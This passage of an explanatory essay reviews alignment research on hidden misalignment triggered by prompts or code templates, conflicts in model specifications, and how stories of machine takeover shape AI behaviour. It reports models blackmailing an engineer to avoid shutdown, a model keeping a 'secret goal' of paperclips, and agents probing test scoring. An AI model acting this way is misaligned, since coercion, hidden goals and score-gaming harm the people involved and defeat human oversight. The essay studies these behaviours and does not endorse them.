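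Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", made the models answer as Hitler again in a substantial share of cases. So did some instructions that shared only a few words with the original. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, worked much better, and only very similar wording undid its effect. The researchers warn against generalizing from two prompts. Still, a developer who tested the first set of models with ordinary questions would have thought the problem was solved.

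The effect was weaker when training was closer to the way companies train their best models. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained with an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully. When the wrong answers in its training data came from another model, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions had no effect. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

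Mixing bad data with good data can hide misbehavior in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to put its answer in a template that looked like computer code, the rate rose to 25%, even though the prompt included no request for bad behavior. A user could trigger such behavior without knowing it existed, so users can't rely on careful wording to prevent it.

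### Conflicts and gaps in written principles

Companies also write long documents that set out how their models should behave, usually called model specifications or constitutions, and use them in training. The problem of the burning building comes up again here, because the principles have to cover situations that the writers never imagined.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations where principles conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user has half an hour before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's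 IT costs. A model can't fully do what the user asks while being honest about the uncertainty.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. The researchers used another model to score each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. They counted disagreement as high if the standard deviation was at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to differ by 3 points or more. Out of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

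Disagreement alone doesn't mean that a specification is faulty, because different companies may want different things. So the researchers also had three AI models judge five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's own published specification. In the requests where the five models disagreed most, the judges found all five answers problematic 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and some with more than one reasonable interpretation.

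These percentages don't tell us how often ordinary users run into a contradiction, since the researchers designed every request to be difficult. The judges were also unsure what the specification required. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, but they would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

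The judges agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance, so they got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Some of their disagreements came from reading the same words differently, which is evidence that the words needed clarifying.

Clearer wording may not lead every model to the same interpretation. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tested principles that an AI system had inferred from people's choices between answers. Two different models applying the same principle agreed 72.2% of the time on which of two answers it favored, while one model applying it twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. A single model's inconsistency could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, but some of it seems to reflect real differences in interpretation.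 A company can't assume that its next model will interpret a specification the same way as the model it was tested on.

Developers can respond to gaps in a specification by writing more detailed rules, or by writing fewer and relying on the model's judgment. Anthropic tried both in its early work on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity behaved quite well, and was better at detecting harm than a model trained on human ratings. More specific principles gave the developers better control over particular kinds of behavior. The success of such a vague instruction is hard to reconcile with the idea that any gap in a specification leads to disaster. The instruction was enough because the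 model had already learned from human writing roughly what people mean by it.

The constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 relies mostly on judgment rather than rules. It explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways, so that Claude can work out what to do in cases the document doesn't mention. It also absolutely prohibits a few actions that could be catastrophic, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that favoring judgment over rules should in principle make a model more robust when circumstances are new or changing.

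A rule against editing tests leaves unclear whether an agent may edit the program that runs them, but an agent that knows the reason for the rule can work out the answer. An agent with bad motives could work out the same answer and ignore it, or use its freedom to interpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them. Firm prohibitions make violations easier to detect, so it makes sense to keep some where a mistake would be irreversible. Explaining the reasons for rules might also help a model acquire better motives during training, but Jose and Stastny's model could defend the idea it had read about in thousands of documents and still became worse. To find out whether a constitution has changed what a model wants, developers have to test how the model behaves when following the constitution would mean giving up something, such as a high score.

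## How stories of machine takeover shape expectations

A constitution is a small part of the text about AI that a language model is trained on. That text also includes a century of plays, novels and films in which machines turn on people. People have grown up with the same stories, which may help explain why the paperclip maximizer seems silly to some and obvious to others.

| Work | What the machine wants | Why it wants that | How people fare |
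|---|---|---|---|
| *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Goethe's poem, 1797; Disney's film, 1940) | To carry water | A literal command | The sorcerer returns in time |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | To have no masters, then to be the master | Resentment | One man survives |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To complete its mission and stay switched on | Conflicting orders, according to the novel | One astronaut survives and disconnects it |
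| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | To end war by ruling the world | An order to keep the peace | The computer wins |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | To survive | It sees people as a threat | The heroine destroys the robot that hunts her |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Energy from human bodies, and control | Survival after a war with people | A small resistance fights on |
| *Universal Paperclips* (2017) | Paperclips | The rules of the game | Nobody stops it |

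These works contain two kinds of machine. Some are servants that carry out their orders to the letter, like the broom that floods the sorcerer's house. Others are enemies that scheme against people for reasons a person might have. *The Terminator* has both. Skynet, a military computer network, decides to exterminate humanity before humanity can switch it off, and the robot it sends back in time single-mindedly tries to carry out its order to kill one person.

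Someone who pictures the machine as a servant will probably hear the paperclip story as a warning about careless orders, and reply that a clever machine would know what its owner meant. Those who picture it as an enemy will expect a motive that matches the scale of the crime, and find paperclips absurd. So fiction may encourage both parts of the usual objection, about what the machine would understand and what it would want. Only *Universal Paperclips* comes close to the machine Yudkowsky describes, which understands people and doesn't hate them, but wants something that means nothing to them. The game's designer, Frank Lantz, took the idea from the thought experiment.

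### What a plot needs

An audience usually has to understand what the villain wants within a few minutes. Motives like fear of death and anger at cruel masters need no explanation. A machine that wanted a certain arrangement of molecules, for no reason anyone could sympathize with, would be much harder to write. *Universal Paperclips* avoids the problem by having the player act as the machine. Players click a button, watch the number of paperclips rise, and soon want it to rise faster.

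Stories also have to give their heroes a chance to win. Bostrom once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no other civilization to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off a robot army, but not much fun to watch. *Colossus* and *R.U.R.* are only partial exceptions. People lose in both, but they have time to argue with the machines and fight back, and in *R.U.R.* the robots inherit the world.

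This selection makes fiction a poor guide to which motives are common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that only 1% of the ways a machine might turn on people involve a grudge, but that a plot with a grudge is 200 times as likely to reach the screen as one without. The share of films with grudges would be

(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 67%

A regular filmgoer would then think that grudges were the main danger.

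### Arguing from invented events

Yudkowsky uses the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for drawing conclusions about the real world from things a writer made up. According to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, he first used the term in a 2003 talk, the same year as his message about paperclips. He set out the argument in an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He says that when advanced AI comes up, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

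People treat films about machine takeover as historical cases, though few believe the films are prophecies. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films. But people still ask, "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war had happened and might happen again. Yudkowsky once did this himself. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that the character was fictional, and that the only fact was that Vinge had chosen to write him that way.

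Correcting for the usual distortions of fiction wouldn't be enough, in his view, because a story can't express uncertainty. He parodies a science-fiction hero whose sword is titanium with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A real author has to choose, and every choice makes the story less likely to come true. Yudkowsky suggests that a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might take 100 bits to pick out from the alternatives. The odds that it is true are then given by

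log₂(odds) = −100 + bits of evidence

With 98 bits of evidence, the odds of the scenario are 1 to 4, and with seven more bits they are 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and a person who begins by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules is considering it without that evidence.

A film also shapes the questions people ask afterward. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long war between two sides, so people ask who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind engineers could build, or how much depends on how a machine starts out.

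Another of Yudkowsky's examples, which Bostrom quotes, concerns motives. The covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien, known as a bug-eyed monster, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky thinks the artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find women attractive. The artist saw the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice.

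Writers of films about AI may make the same mistake with power and freedom, which almost any human audience would think worth having. A machine might seek either as a means to something else, but we can't assume it would enjoy ruling. People who say no intelligent machine could want paperclips may be making the mistake in reverse. Paperclips seem pointless to us, so we can easily treat pointlessness as a property of the paperclips that any sufficiently clever mind would detect.

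However, the example assumes that the monster evolved elsewhere and had never met a human. A monster that had learned everything it knew from pulp magazines might well carry off women in torn dresses, because the monsters in those magazines do. Language models are in a similar position.

### What stories are good for

Science fiction writers have often thought hard about the future, so their stories are worth considering. A story can show that a general claim is false, or at least that it needs a better defense. For example, *Colossus* describes how a machine built to keep the peace could come to threaten people. Anyone who claims this could never happen has to say which step is impossible, even if the story is very unlikely to come true.

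Philosophers use thought experiments in the same way. Yudkowsky himself uses invented stories, including those about the mother in the burning building and Gandhi's pill. These are reasonable uses of fiction because the reader can check each step of the reasoning without believing the events happened. Stories can also suggest mechanisms for researchers to test, but they aren't evidence of how often those mechanisms occur, because the author decides what happens.

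Yudkowsky replies that borrowed stories do the most damage by stopping people from imagining anything else. That seems a good reason to read more widely and ask what each writer left out, but not much of a reason to give up fiction.

### The paperclip story under the same test

The story of the paperclip maximizer is invented, so it is no more evidence about what machines will do than *The Terminator* is. It is still useful as a counterexample to the claim that great intelligence guarantees good aims. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts this use of the story but objects when people assume, without saying so, that a machine would keep a trivial goal however long it thought about it. The objection is fair, because readers who picture paperclip factories spreading across space may feel they have seen such a goal last for millions of years, when the story's author simply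 stipulated that it did.

The paperclip story can also frame the debate badly. "Will it want paperclips?" is as narrow a question as "Will it be like *The Matrix*?", and people who answer no may overlook other possible goals, such as Yudkowsky's example of giant clocks.

The same essay also argues that the paperclip maximizer is "not alien enough", because humans tend to invent gods who are all-powerful but petty. The gods of Greek myth, for example, have enormous powers and quarrel over trifles. If people tend to imagine powerful beings this way, the popularity of the paperclip story reflects that tendency and is not evidence about machines.

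But the charge doesn't show that the story is wrong, because people's reasons for inventing an idea don't determine whether it is true. "Petty" is also a human judgment, much like the artist's view of the woman in the torn dress. We call the Greek gods petty because they care more about honor and jealousy than we think such powerful beings should, whereas a paperclip maximizer has no pride. The essay's own candidate, a mind that values intelligence above everything, is at least as open to suspicion, since it is the kind of god that intellectuals would invent.

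In some ways the paperclip story is unlike a film plot, because the machine bears no grudge and the heroes have no chance. But it still had to spread, which favored a story that was short, funny and easy to retell. Molecular squiggles are closer to what Yudkowsky says he meant, but far fewer people have heard of them.

### What audiences believe

In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a nationally representative survey of how about a thousand people in Britain felt about these stories. A quarter thought AI meant robots. The researchers described eight common ideas about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The idea that AI would become more powerful than people was among the best known.

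Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of films more directly in a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose their own targets. Their paper is titled "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No". People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The films might have influenced them, or people who already found the subject alarming might have been drawn to the films.

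Neither study measured what people thought a dangerous machine would want. The British survey was about hopes and fears for the future, and the experiment was about support for a type of weapon. So it is plausible, but still a guess, that films have taught people to expect villains with human motives. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch different films and later asking them why an imaginary AI had attacked its owners.

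Researchers also sometimes shape their work to suit an audience. In a well-known test from 2025, an AI in a fictional company learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Many models tried to blackmail the engineer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told a journalist that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The result is real, but the team chose the scenario partly because, like a film plot, it has a secret, a threat and a motive that everyone understands.

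### Changing what a model reads about AI

Experiments are easier to run on models than on filmgoers, because researchers can control all of a model's training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The versions differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

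The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios and told it that it was an AI assistant. Each scenario had one good option and one bad one, and the bad option usually offered something like survival, resources or freedom from control. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers used the rest to test whether the effect would spread. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training.

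| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The documents about bad behavior made little difference. A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 51% could mean that the model hadn't learned how an AI assistant would act, rather than that it had learned to act badly. The same doubt applies to the 45% for ordinary text. Removing discussion of AI did help, which suggests that ordinary text about AI has some harmful influence on a model like this.

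Tice and colleagues next trained all four versions in the same way to be helpful and safe assistants. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the version given documents about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text. The version given extra documents about bad AIs now also did better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. Frightening stories may therefore do less harm than one would expect, at least if the model is trained on them early. When the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

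The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a plan. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, either. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and plot summaries. The ordinary web text contained both novels and warnings from AI safety researchers, so essays about paperclip maximizers may be part of the problem.

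The experiment also doesn't show what a model would want for its own sake, because the researchers wrote the bad options to be useful for many different goals. A model that chose to copy its values into its successor might have had any values.

### Claude's blackmail and its secret paperclips

In May 2026 Anthropic said that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Many readers will have seen a stronger version of the claim, such as the headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

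In the company's more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior and concluded that it mostly hadn't. Anthropic had trained Claude to behave well in conversation but had given it very little safety training for work with tools, such as an email account. The researchers think the model took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of how an AI would act, which they say it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

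One piece of evidence comes from a similar test about sabotaging research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character called Claude, so under a different name the model fell back on its expectations about AIs in general.

The researchers also tried to change those expectations by training models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories were about blackmail, but the models misbehaved less. Training on a larger set of documents about Claude's constitution, including many such stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories in which AI characters set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

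This shows that stories can change how a model behaves, but a remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues had even more success with a small set of conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to a user facing a moral dilemma. These conversations almost eliminated the misbehavior, although they had nothing to do with fictional robots. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to remove stories about evil machines from a large model's training text and see whether the model still tried blackmail. Tice and colleagues did something similar, but their models were too small for such a test.

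According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. Anthropic says it can't rule out other situations in which a model would do serious harm.

The paperclip story has affected how some AI models describe their own goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reminded itself to keep the goal hidden, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. *The Persona Selection Model* also reports that models early in their assistant training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make as many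 paperclips as possible.

Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Completing the half-written sentence required naming a secret goal, and the model named the one that fictional AIs are best known for. Yudkowsky and Bostrom chose the paperclip example because it was arbitrary, but it is now one of the goals a language model is most likely to claim.

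### What a copied villain would want

Marks and colleagues explain such behavior by saying that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is a clue about who the assistant is. In the language of probability,

P(villain | cheats) = P(cheats | villain) × P(villain) / P(cheats)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a villain would cheat on a programming task 90% of the time and a decent character 10% of the time. If the model initially assigns a 10% chance to an AI assistant being a villain, one example of cheating raises that chance to 50%. If it starts at 1%, the same example raises it to only about 8%. So a model trained on fewer stories about evil AIs might learn less from the same bad example. The success of inoculation prompting also fits the formula, because both characters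 would probably cheat if asked to, which makes the cheating weak evidence of a villain.

If this account is right, the argument against generalizing from fiction needs an exception. What HAL did to his crew is some evidence about a machine that learned how AIs behave partly from stories about HAL, though it is no evidence about machines in general.

A model that copied HAL would be very different from a paperclip maximizer. HAL is proud of his record, devoted to the mission, polite to the crew and afraid of being disconnected. A model that had already learned the character could pick him out with a few bits, just as it could pick out human happiness, but a full description of what he cares about would be long. Even revenge depends on ideas about fairness and blame that a paperclip maximizer would never need. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such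 as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than from alien drives.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that many predictions of disaster wrongly assume a machine with a single narrow goal, when real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives. He still takes the danger seriously because stories about rebellion might lead a model to rebel, and a model might seek power because it had acquired a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any goal the mastermind has.

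An AI that copied a fictional villain could be as deadly as a paperclip maximizer, but people might recognize it more easily. Investigators know what resentment looks like, and they could compare a model's internal activity with the many examples in human writing. An AI with human motives might also bargain, hesitate or want an audience, none of which would help a paperclip maximizer.

A model could also copy the paperclip maximizer itself, playing a character with a crude goal. It might abandon that goal whenever the conversation moved on, as Claude did. But a very capable model that controlled real factories and kept up the role for months would do the same damage as one that really had the goal.

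All this depends on how much of a model's behavior comes from the character it plays. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* leaves open whether later training also gives models goals that belong to no character, and warns that longer and more intensive training might make them less like personas. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to learn how their test was scored. None of the machines in the table has a goal like that, and the agents' behavior is easier to explain by training that rewards high scores than by the influence of films.
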